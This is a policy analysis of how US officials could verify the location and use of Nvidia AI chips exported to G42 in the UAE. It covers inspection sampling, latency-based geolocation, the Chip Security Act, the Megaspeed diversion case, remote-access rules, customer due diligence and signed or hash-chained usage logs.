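A conflict of interest can weaken an official assurance even if nobody took a bribe. Helberg's due diligence may have been as thorough as he said, but the findings are secret, so outsiders have to take the word of an administration whose president's family was in business with the chairman of the company under review. The licensing file would help outsiders judge the review, especially if it recorded what each agency advised and who knew about the Aryam deal. The Block's *House launches probe into $500 Million UAE deal* (2026) reported that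 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House's China committee, asked World Liberty for its records in February 2026. As a minority member, he could not issue a subpoena on his own. Just Security expected scrutiny of the chip sales to intensify if Congress changed hands. Democrats won both houses in November, and from January 2027 their committee chairs will be able to demand the documents.

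## Confirming that the chips are where they should be

An American inspector can check where a chip is without trusting G42 or the officials who vouched for it, either by visiting the data centre or by having a computer at a known location send the chip a message and time the reply. A visit is better for establishing exactly which machines are in a building, including those that are switched off or still in boxes, but visits are expensive and each shows only what was there that day. Timed replies are cheap enough to run every hour, which suits G42's promise of "continuous" visibility, but they cover only chips that are running and usually give only a rough location. G42 has not said which method it will use.

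### Counting chips in person

The basic inspection is an inventory, in which the inspector compares the serial numbers on the machines with a list of what should be there. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how this would work for AI chips. The company gives inspectors its inventory, rack map and delivery records before the visit. Inspectors then check a random sample of serial numbers, photograph the equipment and report any discrepancies to BIS.

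The list should not come only from G42, because a company that had sold some chips could leave them off it. BIS has its own figures from licence applications and export filings, but as Avellar and Grunewald point out, these count past shipments, not what is on site now. Chips that G42 receives without an individual licence will not have a licence application either. BIS could require regular inventory records, as it already does for data centres in its Validated End User programme, which approves trusted foreign buyers in advance.

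BIS's export control officer in the UAE would normally make the visit. BIS posts a small number of these officers at American embassies and consulates. They check that the buyer is genuine before an export, and afterwards that the goods arrived and the buyer is using them as declared. The officer in the UAE also covers other countries in the region, and needs the cooperation of the Emirati authorities and G42 to enter a guarded data centre.

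One officer could not read 35,000 serial numbers on a visit, but a random sample can reveal a lot. Suppose the list has N chips and m of them are missing. If the inspector picks n chips at random, the chance that all of them are present is about (1 − n/N)^m. Setting that chance to 5 per cent gives the sample size needed for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one gap. For G42's 35,000 chips, and assuming five minutes per chip, the results are:

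| Missing chips | Share of the total | Chips to inspect | Inspector's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,500 | 10 per cent | about 30 | 2.5 hours |
| 350 | 1 per cent | about 300 | 25 hours |
| 35 | 0.1 per cent | about 2,900 | 240 hours |
| 1 | 0.003 per cent | 33,250 | 2,770 hours |

A sample of 300 is realistic for a visit of several days, but 2,900 would take one person six working weeks. Nvidia usually sells the GB300 in racks of 72, so checking the smaller sample would probably reveal that five racks were missing but could easily miss the loss of half a rack. Counting the racks would also help, since 35,000 chips would fill fewer than 500.

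These figures hold only if the inspector chooses the chips and G42 does not learn the choice early enough to prepare. Chips may also be missing for innocent reasons. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 per cent a year because of faults. At that rate, G42 would replace nearly 160 of its 35,000 chips a year. Without good repair records, an inspector could not tell whether 35 missing chips had been stolen or had been removed because they were broken.

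Inspectors can also be deceived. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, inspectors were shown non-working replicas in place of servers that had already left. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that machines run, and consider a signed reply from a working chip stronger evidence than a serial number.

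They also cite nuclear inspections as a warning. In the 1980s, the International Atomic Energy Agency relied heavily on visits to known facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme. Similarly, an inspector who visits only the buildings on G42's list can confirm what is in them but will not find a building that G42 left out.

Two other methods would reduce the officer's travel. In a video inspection, staff carry a camera through the data centre while an auditor tells them where to go. This costs less than a visit, but Avellar and Grunewald rate it as less effective, partly because AI can now generate convincing live video. They rate random return requests more highly. For these, BIS would pick serial numbers and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. A request for 30 chips would probably catch a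 company that had sold a tenth of its stock. The embassy would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a fake.

Avellar and Grunewald would also let independent auditors do much of this work, because BIS is short of money and staff. BIS would have to accredit the auditors first, and no accreditation system exists yet.

### Timing a chip's reply

To check remotely where a chip is, a trusted computer at a known location, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The signature is evidence of which chip replied, and the delay limits how far the chip can be from the server.

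Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If the chip's reply reaches the server within 2 milliseconds, the signal took at most one millisecond each way, so the chip is at most 200 km from the server. In general, the maximum distance in kilometres is 100 times the round-trip time in milliseconds. Any time the chip spent preparing its answer reduces that distance. The calculation assumes fibre, but even at the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit for a 2-millisecond reply would be 300 km.

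The area within 200 km of the city of Abu Dhabi includes Dubai and part of Oman. The nearest part of China is more than 2,000 km away, and a reply from there by fibre would take at least 20 milliseconds. A fairly crude measurement can therefore distinguish a chip in the UAE from one in China if the server is in or near the UAE.

In this test, a fast reply shows that the responder is near, but a slow one could come from a distant chip or from a nearby chip on a congested network. Alpay and Alpay (2026) make this point in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* and conclude that enforcement needs trusted landmarks close to the chips. A slow or missing reply would give BIS a reason to send someone to look, but would not prove that the chip was gone.

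Their experiments, published in June 2026, show how much the method's accuracy depends on the landmarks. They rented chips in commercial data centres and tested whether network delays were consistent with the advertised locations. In one test with 30 landmarks, the tightest limit on the chip's distance from a landmark was 3,168 km. The method correctly accepted the claimed site in Sofia, Bulgaria, but it also accepted a false one in Reykjavik. With 168 usable landmarks, they placed a B200, a chip from Nvidia's Blackwell line, within 44 km of its claimed site and rejected all 11 false locations. The nearest landmark received its reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which limited the distance to 79 km. For an older V100 chip with no landmark so close, the result was 270 km, and the method again rejected all 11 false locations.

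These results are often precise enough to identify a country, but they come from a few chips whose operators were not trying to deceive anyone. They would also be too coarse to distinguish between buildings in Abu Dhabi, which could matter if G42's campus becomes a network of sites. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) notes that a landmark very close to the chip can give a much more precise location. G42 could host one beside each data hall, but American officials would need to be sure that nobody had tampered with it.

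The method also depends on the right chip giving the reply. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its secret key, so the key would no longer prove which chip had answered. They propose identifying chips by tiny manufacturing differences instead. The chip runs a short program in which its processing units race one another, and the order in which they finish forms a fingerprint. In tests on 24 Nvidia H200 chips, a single run identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time, and taking the better match from two runs raised this to 100 per cent.

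That is promising for a first test, but it covered only 24 chips, far fewer than G42's 35,000. If the single-run error rate stayed at 1.2 per cent, each round of checks would misidentify about 420 of G42's chips, more than the 350 missing in the sampling example. Timing may be a harder problem. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, so even a 1 per cent variation in running time would create an uncertainty of 29 milliseconds, or 2,900 km. Tee and Happel say the timing must be consistent for the method to work, but their tests measured only how well it identified chips.

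Timing replies with the keys already in the chips is closer to practical use. A basic version already exists for Nvidia's H100, and Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia is developing a tool that times replies to Nvidia's servers. The tool will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips, the family that G42 is buying. Its use is optional, and Nvidia runs the servers, so American officials would presumably see the results only if G42 or Nvidia shared them.

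Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle. Avellar and Grunewald put the software development at under $1 million and a network of landmark servers at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers software timing feasible in the near term, but says that strongly tamper-resistant hardware still needs research. Until such hardware exists, an operator with enough skill and control over its network may be able to distort the results.

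Timing also can't locate chips in transit or in a warehouse, because a chip has to be switched on and connected to reply. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend using timed replies as the routine check and reserving visits for high-risk exports and suspicious results. For G42, that could mean daily checks on every installed chip, with the export control officer investigating failures and making surprise visits to the storerooms.

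### The Chip Security Act

No American law yet requires exported chips to have any of this. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, both Republicans, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to change that. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. The committee's version would give the Commerce Secretary up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported advanced chips, so that officials can tell whether someone has diverted them to a forbidden destination.

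The mechanism can be outside the chip. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) allows site audits, timed replies to a landmark server, certification by an American company, or another method that the Secretary approves. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, explains that under the March version one method would be enough and Commerce would choose it. G42 could not provide the certification itself under the 2025 draft, because the certifying company must have its headquarters in the United States or belong to a company that does. The certifying company must also keep secure control of the chips, which Microsoft might be able to promise for its own sites in the UAE but not for G42's.

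Rehman, a blogger who says she has no legal background, also objects that the bill asks for "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice. Her objection is sound, because sampling is less reliable when a company knows the audit date and can prepare for it. An amendment text from June (House Rules Committee, 2026) would let Commerce require a report to BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm what it should. Such reports would matter at least as much as the choice of mechanism, because a missed reply helps only if someone investigates it.

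Chipmakers have given mixed messages about whether the tracking can work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said the representatives never put this in writing, but Nvidia's work on its own location tool makes his account plausible.

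The Center for Cybersecurity Policy raises a different objection, that location features could give attackers a new way into the chips and the systems that run on them. This is a reasonable worry about any new connection to a sensitive machine, but it applies less to audits, which the bill also allows.

Congress had not finished the bill by mid-November 2026. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that Senate leaders of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, planned to include it. They also planned to include the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act, two other bills meant to limit China's access to AI chips and the equipment for making them. On 13 November all three were still under consideration, and on 18 November Rehman wrote that negotiators were expected to release the final text in December. Even if it passes, the one-year deadline means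 the requirement might not apply until late 2027. It also appears to apply when chips are exported or change hands, which could exclude chips G42 already has.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud-computing company in Singapore, shows how hard it can be to find out what a trusted buyer has done with its chips. According to CNN, quoted in Slashdot's *Did Alice Jensen's Megaspeed Bypass America's Controls on Exporting Nvidia Chip* (2026), Megaspeed went from an inactive subsidiary of a Chinese gaming business to one of Asia's biggest buyers of advanced American chips in three years. It became an official Nvidia Cloud Partner and, according to a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia's AI chips after June 2024. American investigators suspect that some of Megaspeed's chips went to China. The company denies it, and no charges were public on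 1 December 2026, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

In a joint statement, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) say that Commerce noticed suspicious activity and opened an investigation in 2024. Commerce asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean law enforcement and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. So the first on-site check the departments describe came about a year after the large purchases began.

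Malaysian trade records show that after Nvidia banned sales to Megaspeed, the company imported at least 17,544 GB300s, worth about $787 million, in November 2025, according to a Bloomberg investigation described in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). That is half the number Commerce approved for G42 in the same month. Nvidia says its ban is still in force and that Commerce has since allowed it to send Megaspeed parts and replacements. The records don't show who supplied the GB300s, but many chips reach customers through server makers and resellers, so a ban on Nvidia's own sales may not be enough to stop deliveries.

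Weeks before those imports, Cotton (2025) wrote to the Commerce Secretary that Malaysia was a high-risk route for diverted chips and a good place to test location checks. Even 35 stolen GB300s would be worth nearly $1.6 million at about $45,000 each, and an inspector would need six weeks to detect the theft with confidence.

The inspections did not settle whether the chips were where they should be, because nobody could be sure that the list of chips to check was accurate. In mid-November 2025 Nvidia told Bloomberg that its checks had found all the hardware in place. But Bloomberg found that Nvidia had given American officials a figure 50,000 too low for the chips sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners. That gap is larger than G42's whole allowance. In December Nvidia said it had checked more warehouses holding the missing hardware, without giving a count of the chips there. Nvidia also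 said it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them told Bloomberg they had no Megaspeed hardware.

Megaspeed relies on the same inspections in its defence. It said in December 2025 that reviews by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had found no evidence of illegal transfers, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). That may be true of the chips they examined. But if the list leaves out 50,000 chips, an inspector can find every chip sampled from it in place and learn nothing about those 50,000.

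The case became a public scandal in November 2026, when Nvidia's Jensen Huang resigned after acknowledging a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. By then, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused Commerce of ignoring reports that Megaspeed was moving Nvidia technology to China, according to The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026). Senator Maria Cantwell had also cited reports that Commerce suspended its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel intervened, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Tells Lutnick* (2026). Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book", and the joint statement says the Justice Department took over the criminal investigation after the June 2025 visit.

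Later evidence is suggestive but incomplete. *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Bloomberg traced a GB300 rack in a Chinese data centre linked to Alice Huang to the server maker Gigabyte. This does not show that the rack passed through Megaspeed. Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that Huang had committed offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases, but warned her for giving inaccurate information about her role. They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, according to *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (The Straits Times, 2026).

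Timed replies could have reduced the uncertainty sooner. A chip running in China could not have replied to a server in Malaysia within a few milliseconds, and BIS could have asked about the serial numbers of any chips that never replied. But someone would still have needed a complete list of the chips and the authority to act on the results. For G42, BIS could build such a list from the serial numbers recorded by Nvidia and every server maker that supplies G42, and compare it with G42's own list.

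Even a complete list would not have addressed Cantwell's other accusation, that Commerce let Chinese companies train advanced models on American chips held overseas. The serial number and response time of a GB300 in Abu Dhabi don't depend on who is using it, so checking them would not reveal whether the user was a Chinese company.

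## Controlling who can use the machines

G42 plans to keep unauthorised users off its American chips with the RTE's four kinds of control: access limits, staff screening, monitoring and segregation. Most well-run data centres have some version of these, and an inspector could test all four. If anyone has tested them at G42, the results are not public.

### The controls inside the RTE

Physical access controls are the guards, badge readers and locked racks that keep strangers away from the servers. Someone who reaches a server can steal a chip, copy a disk or plug in a device that lets them connect remotely later. In October 2025 Semafor reported that G42 had locked down its sites and kept the computing equipment physically separate from the security cameras and cooling systems. The separation makes it harder for an attacker who breaks into poorly protected building equipment to reach the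 servers from there. An inspector could test these controls by comparing door records with staff rotas and visitor lists, or by hiring people to try to get in.

Digital access controls determine who can log in and what they can do afterwards. Administrators need the closest monitoring because they can create accounts for outsiders and sometimes erase the evidence. BTW Media's *G42 and the Proof Burden of Sovereign AI Workloads*, a commentary for G42's customers, advises them to ask for administrator lists, service logs and details of support access. An American inspector would want the same documents and could also check whether former employees' accounts still work.

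Semafor described G42's encryption as "military-level" because it uses FIPS 140-2, a general US government standard for encryption products. Civilian agencies and private companies also use the standard. The government publishes a certificate for each product that passes, so G42 could easily identify the certified products it relies on.

Staff screening is meant to keep out employees who might misuse their access. According to Semafor, G42 screens workers and visitors thoroughly and does not let Chinese nationals work at its data centres. Nationality is a crude test, since people of any nationality can take bribes. The ban also seems to cover only people who work on site, although much cloud maintenance can be done from abroad.

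Microsoft, G42's partner, used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain the Defense Department's cloud systems, according to Dudley and Burke (2025), in *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work*. People handling the sensitive data had to be American citizens or permanent residents, so Microsoft assigned "digital escorts" to work with the foreign engineers. Top Pentagon officials said they had not known about the arrangement until journalists asked. Screening everyone who entered the building would not have revealed the arrangement, so an inspector at G42 would need a list of everyone who can reach the systems from anywhere, including its suppliers' support staff.

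Monitoring and logging can catch misuse that the other controls fail to prevent. Semafor reported that G42 watches for anomalies in real time, including changes in computing levels that might mean a customer is training a very large model. The best test would be a staged breach, in which a cooperating employee starts an unauthorised job and inspectors time how long G42 takes to notice and stop it. This would not show whether the logs are complete and unaltered, a problem G42 hopes to address with signed usage records.

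Segregation keeps the controlled chips apart from the rest of G42's systems and keeps customers apart from one another. Without it, an employee in another G42 business, or a hacker who had broken into that business, might be able to reach the chips over the company network. A network diagram would show the intended barriers, and a testing team could check whether they work by trying to cross them from an ordinary G42 account.

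All four controls enforce a list of authorised users that G42 draws up, so they can work very well and still admit the wrong people. They protect much better against intruders and dishonest employees than against a decision by G42's management to let someone in. Inspectors would therefore need to see the list and the reasons behind it, as well as the controls themselves.

### What "NIST SP 800-53 principles" means

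The NIST SP 800-53 catalogue contains about a thousand security requirements and optional additions, grouped into 20 families such as access control, staff security and physical protection. The requirement on managing accounts, for example, covers who approves a new account and how quickly someone must disable an old one. Many requirements leave a blank for the organisation to fill in, so one company might disable a former employee's account within an hour and another within a month, and both could say they followed the catalogue.

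US agencies start with a low, moderate or high set of requirements for each system, depending on how much harm a breach could do, and adjust it. An assessor then examines documents, interviews staff and tests equipment to decide whether the system meets each requirement. Cloud companies that want to sell to US agencies usually go through a version of this process with an independent assessor.

G42's reference to the catalogue's "principles" does not commit the company to the low, moderate or high set, or to any particular requirement. A company could follow the principle that only authorised people should have accounts and still leave hundreds of old accounts open. An assessor would record those accounts as a failure to meet a named requirement, with a deadline for fixing it.

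G42's cloud business has an entry in a public security registry, Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for G42 Cloud Technology LLC*. The registry offers a standard questionnaire in which cloud providers answer yes, no or not applicable to questions about their security controls and can explain their answers. This helps customers compare providers, but the answers are self-reported, and G42's listing is not about the RTE.

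Al Otaiba promised outside validation of the RTE in May 2025. A year later, Core42's chief executive was still stressing the need for a "verified" control regime at a dinner in Washington, according to the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council. The council's summary gives no details of any verification. Outsiders would need to know who carried out an assessment, which requirements it used, when it took place and how many failures remained unresolved in order to judge it.

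SP 800-53 is designed mainly to protect a system from unauthorized users, so even a perfect assessment would not reveal whether a customer that has passed every login check is owned by a company in Beijing.

### What the Microsoft agreement added

The Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement of 2024 makes some of G42's security promises contractual obligations. According to the UAE Embassy, American lawmakers and national security officials helped shape its binding standards for cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI. The agreement also gives Microsoft a reason to monitor G42. Because Microsoft runs the Azure systems that the agreement appears to cover, it can check accounts and customers without waiting for a report from G42.

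The public knows the agreement mainly through summaries. The embassy lists the subjects it covers, and Chavez describes its penalties and probable limits. Neither explains what the standards require, how Microsoft checks that they are met, or which customers the two companies must refuse, so outsiders cannot tell whether the agreement is stricter than the RTE.

### Renting chips under US law

For years, US law made it much harder for a Chinese company to buy an advanced AI chip than to rent one. Since 17 November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply these chips to any business whose headquarters or ultimate parent (the company at the top of its ownership chain) is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule applies wherever the business itself is located. Sales to a Chinese-owned buyer in the UAE, for example, would still need a licence, according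 to Mondaq.

The Biden administration had moved the part of this requirement covering the most powerful chips into the Diffusion Rule, so when BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, exporters wondered whether the older requirement still applied. A year later, BIS said that it did in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May. In June, BIS confirmed in its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) that the guidance also covers products containing the chips, such as servers.

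It is unclear how many chips reached Chinese-owned companies abroad in the meantime, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*. The guidance let "bona fide operators" of data centres keep using the chips they had, but Holland & Knight (2026) noted that BIS did not define the phrase.

BIS did not treat cloud computing services as exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains that data centres in South-East Asia and the Middle East could therefore generally rent advanced chips to companies in China, and that many businesses emerged to do so. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Abu Dhabi that needed a licence to buy a GB300 could usually rent one from a nearby data centre.

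BIS could still forbid such rentals case by case, by writing a condition into the data centre's export licence. Just Security says Washington used such conditions to limit Chinese remote access to data centres in the UAE. The July 2026 rule removed those limits by letting G42 and other approved entities receive chips without individual licences. For the next four months, chips could therefore arrive in Abu Dhabi with no licence condition against renting them to Chinese companies.

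BIS largely closed that gap with a new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), which took effect on 19 November. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls it the first policy response to the scandal around Jensen Huang, although The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggests the idea was older. Unusually, the Treasury, whose secretary had criticised Commerce over Megaspeed, wrote the rule with the National Security Council, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

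The rule still does not treat renting as an export. It requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold is a combined 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. On Nvidia's specifications, a GB300 can do about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second:

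15,000 × 4 = 60,000 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 60,000 = 200 chips

So the threshold is about 200 GB300s, which is fewer than three full racks and less than 0.6 per cent of the 35,000 that Commerce approved for G42. A data centre would need more than 570 of Nvidia's older H200 chips to reach it, because a January rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) puts each one below 21,000 TPP.

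The table shows the effect on a Chinese-owned company in Abu Dhabi. It assumes that the data centre has no other such customers and that its own licences contain no extra conditions.

| What the company does | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Buys 100 GB300s | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| Rents 100 GB300s | Usually no licence needed | Usually no licence needed |
| Rents 300 GB300s | Usually no licence needed | Licence needed |

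The rule does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products or videos for an online service. It does cover changes of use after delivery, so G42 could not import chips for an Emirati customer and later give a Chinese company access above the threshold without a licence. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or risk being cut off from future exports. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements "contestable", so operators may challenge them.

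Congress could strengthen BIS's legal authority by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would let it control remote access directly, issue licences for it and punish violations. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. Senators Dave McCormick, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, had introduced a Senate version in December 2025, according to McCormick's office (*Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). Latham & Watkins noted that the House bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, and Freshfields reported on 30 July that the Senate had still not voted.

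Freshfields thought the bill might pass as part of the annual defence bill, which was stuck until after the elections, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that the Senate version of the bill defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

A weaker proposal, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). This could help an honest provider that notices something suspicious, but it would do little about a provider that stays silent to keep a customer.

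### Checking one customer

The November rule requires data centres to do "robust due diligence" on their customers. A hypothetical customer, Dune Speech, registered in Abu Dhabi, might ask Core42 for 144 GB300s (two full racks) for three months, saying it wants to train a model to recognise spoken Arabic.

Core42 would first verify Dune Speech's legal identity by comparing the application with the official register, checking the directors' passports and confirming that the bank account paying the bill belongs to the company. A shell company can pass all these checks because its registration is genuine. Core42 should be more suspicious if Dune Speech is two months old, has no engineers or wants someone else to pay.

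The owners are harder to establish. Suppose a holding company in Singapore owns Dune Speech, a fund in the Cayman Islands owns the holding company, and a business in Shenzhen owns 60 per cent of the fund. Dune Speech's ultimate parent is probably in China, but the Emirati register does not show this. If the Shenzhen business owned only 20 per cent, it would probably not be the parent, but under the November rule, data centres must still look for "any direct or indirect ownership or control". A small shareholder might control a company through board seats or a private contract. Many offshore registers do not publish owners' names, so Core42 would have to ask Dune Speech for ownership documents and turn the company away if it refused.

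Core42 would then compare the stated purpose with the amount of computing. A GB300 might sustain about 1,000 trillion useful operations a second during training. Over three months, 144 of them would perform roughly 10^24 operations, slightly more than Meta needed in 2023 to train the largest version of Llama 2, a general-purpose language model. Most speech models need far less. Dune Speech might plan to train an unusually large speech model, train something else, or rent the spare capacity to others. Core42 could ask for a training plan and the size of the data set before deciding.

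The 144 chips come to 8.64 million TPP, which is below the licensing threshold even if Dune Speech is Chinese-owned. But the threshold appears to apply to a data centre's combined supply to all such companies. If another Chinese-owned customer already had 72 chips, the total would be 12.96 million, and the supply would need a licence. Sites that share work over a network as a single system count as one data centre, which could matter if G42's campus becomes a network of data centres. Core42 would therefore need an accurate total for all its Chinese-owned customers across those sites, and the total would be wrong if it had misidentified any of them.

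After approving a customer, Core42 would need to repeat the ownership check regularly and whenever the customer asks for more chips. Dune Speech, for example, could be sold to a Chinese company in its second month. Its staff could also share their login details with engineers in Shenzhen. Core42 could look for logins from unexpected places, although a user can hide their location by connecting through a server in Abu Dhabi.

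The hardest case is a customer that has customers of its own. If Dune Speech were a cloud company, Core42 would see one account while hundreds of businesses it didn't know used the chips. Core42 could require Dune Speech to run the same checks and open its files to inspection, but would still depend on Dune Speech to do the checks well. The campus has this problem on a much larger scale, because the American cloud companies there will also serve their own customers.

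G42 reportedly screens its customers thoroughly, but it has not published the standard they must meet or how many it has refused. American inspectors could test the screening by picking customer files at random and independently tracing who owns each company. They could also create a company like Dune Speech, with a hidden Chinese parent, and see whether Core42 approves it.

### How Chinese companies have rented chips abroad

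The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia that March with hard drives holding 80 terabytes of training data. Their employer, a Chinese company, had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre. It had earlier signed its rental agreement through a Singapore subsidiary, but when scrutiny there increased, it set up a Malaysian company with three Malaysian directors and an offshore parent.

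Checks of legal identity and directors' nationality would have found a genuine Malaysian company with Malaysian directors. Only the ownership check could have led back to China, and only if it went beyond the offshore parent. According to the newspaper, the data centre operator had asked the Chinese company to use a local entity. If so, the operator knew who the customer was and helped to obscure the connection. Any operator that both checks its customers and collects rent from them could do the same.

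The case also shows a possible weakness in the Remote Access Security Act. Under the Act's definition, as Freshfields describes it, access is remote only if the user is in a different place from the chip, so engineers working inside the data centre might not be covered. The November rule avoids this problem because it is based on where the customer has its headquarters.

In November 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai, was getting access to about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at a data centre in Jakarta. The Indonesian telecoms company Indosat had bought the servers, and INF Tech was to use them. Customer checks would have identified INF Tech easily, but the law at the time generally allowed the rental. The chips would be far above the threshold that BIS set a year later, so the same deal would now need a licence.

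Stricter checks would have helped in Malaysia, provided someone other than the operator had done or reviewed them. In Indonesia, they would not have helped until the law changed. For G42, the Indonesian case shows that "authorised" can mean very little unless the company explains who is eligible. A Chinese-owned customer renting 100 GB300s could be lawful under the November rule, but the congressmen who heard Helberg promise assurance against improper use are unlikely to have had such a customer in mind.

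### Attacks on the data centres

The RTE can't protect the chips from missiles. Iranian attacks damaged Amazon's data centres in both the UAE and Bahrain, and when Just Security reviewed the damage in July, the company's servers in both countries had been offline since early March. By then the ceasefire had collapsed and Iranian missiles had hit Amazon's data centres in Bahrain again. Iran's Revolutionary Guards had also released a video threatening Stargate UAE.

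A Just Security article estimates that even a six-month delay, 10 per cent higher construction costs and war insurance at 0.5 per cent of the investment each year would probably make a data centre in the UAE less profitable than one in the United States. The estimate excludes the cost of a direct hit.

An attack can also weaken access controls. Firefighters and repair crews have to enter quickly, staff may have to leave, and the door readers and cameras may lose power. Damaged servers can leave the site as scrap with working chips still inside. G42 could prepare by screening repair crews in advance and recording the serial number of every chip that leaves, including broken ones.

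Customers will also want their work moved somewhere safe. BTW Media advises them to ask G42 where it keeps its backups and whether it has tested its recovery plan. American officials have reason to ask the same questions, because a backup site with weaker controls would be easier for an unauthorised user to access.

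## Recording what the chips do

An approved customer can still use G42's chips for something it never declared, so American officials would also want a record of the work the chips do. G42 has published no design for the cryptographic tracking it announced in February, although the UAE Embassy now writes on its website as if the system were running. The embassy says that G42 "is piloting" the common operating picture and that cryptography tracks every "token" and workload on the cluster. Neither G42 nor the embassy has published results from the pilot or named an outsider who has examined it. Readers can therefore judge only how much the known tracking methods could show.

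### Signatures, hash chains and attestation

Suppose the software that schedules work in a G42 data centre logs each job when it ends. One entry might record that customer 88 used 72 chips from 09:00 to 17:00.

A digital signature would tie that line to G42. The company keeps a secret number, the private key, and publishes a matching public key. A program combines the private key with the line to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the line. If someone changed 72 to 27, the check would fail. A valid signature therefore shows that someone with the private key signed that exact text. It does not show that the text is true, and G42 could later sign a second version with 27 in it. Officials would have to trust whoever holds the key to sign only one accurate version.

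A hash chain makes it much harder to swap one version for another later. A hash function turns any text into a short code of fixed length. The same text always gives the same code, a one-character change gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share a code under a good modern function. Each line's code also depends on the code before it:

code 2 = hash(code 1 + line 2)

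code 3 = hash(code 2 + line 3)

If G42 altered line 2, code 2 and every later code would change. An outsider who had kept a copy of the latest code would notice. If no outsider had a copy, G42 could alter the line, recalculate the codes and present a chain with no visible fault. If G42 sent the latest code to BIS every hour, it could rewrite only the last hour of the log without being detected. BIS would have to store the codes safely, and it would still depend on G42 to write a correct line for every job.

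Hardware attestation addresses that dependence by identifying the software that writes the log. It uses the secret key built into each processor, and the manufacturer certifies the matching public key. When the machine starts, it calculates hashes of the software it loads. An inspector's computer then sends a random number, as in a location check, and the processor signs the number and the hashes with its secret key. The inspector compares the hashes with those of an approved version. In practice, the Nvidia chip reports on its own internal software and the server's main processor reports on the rest, so the inspector needs both reports.

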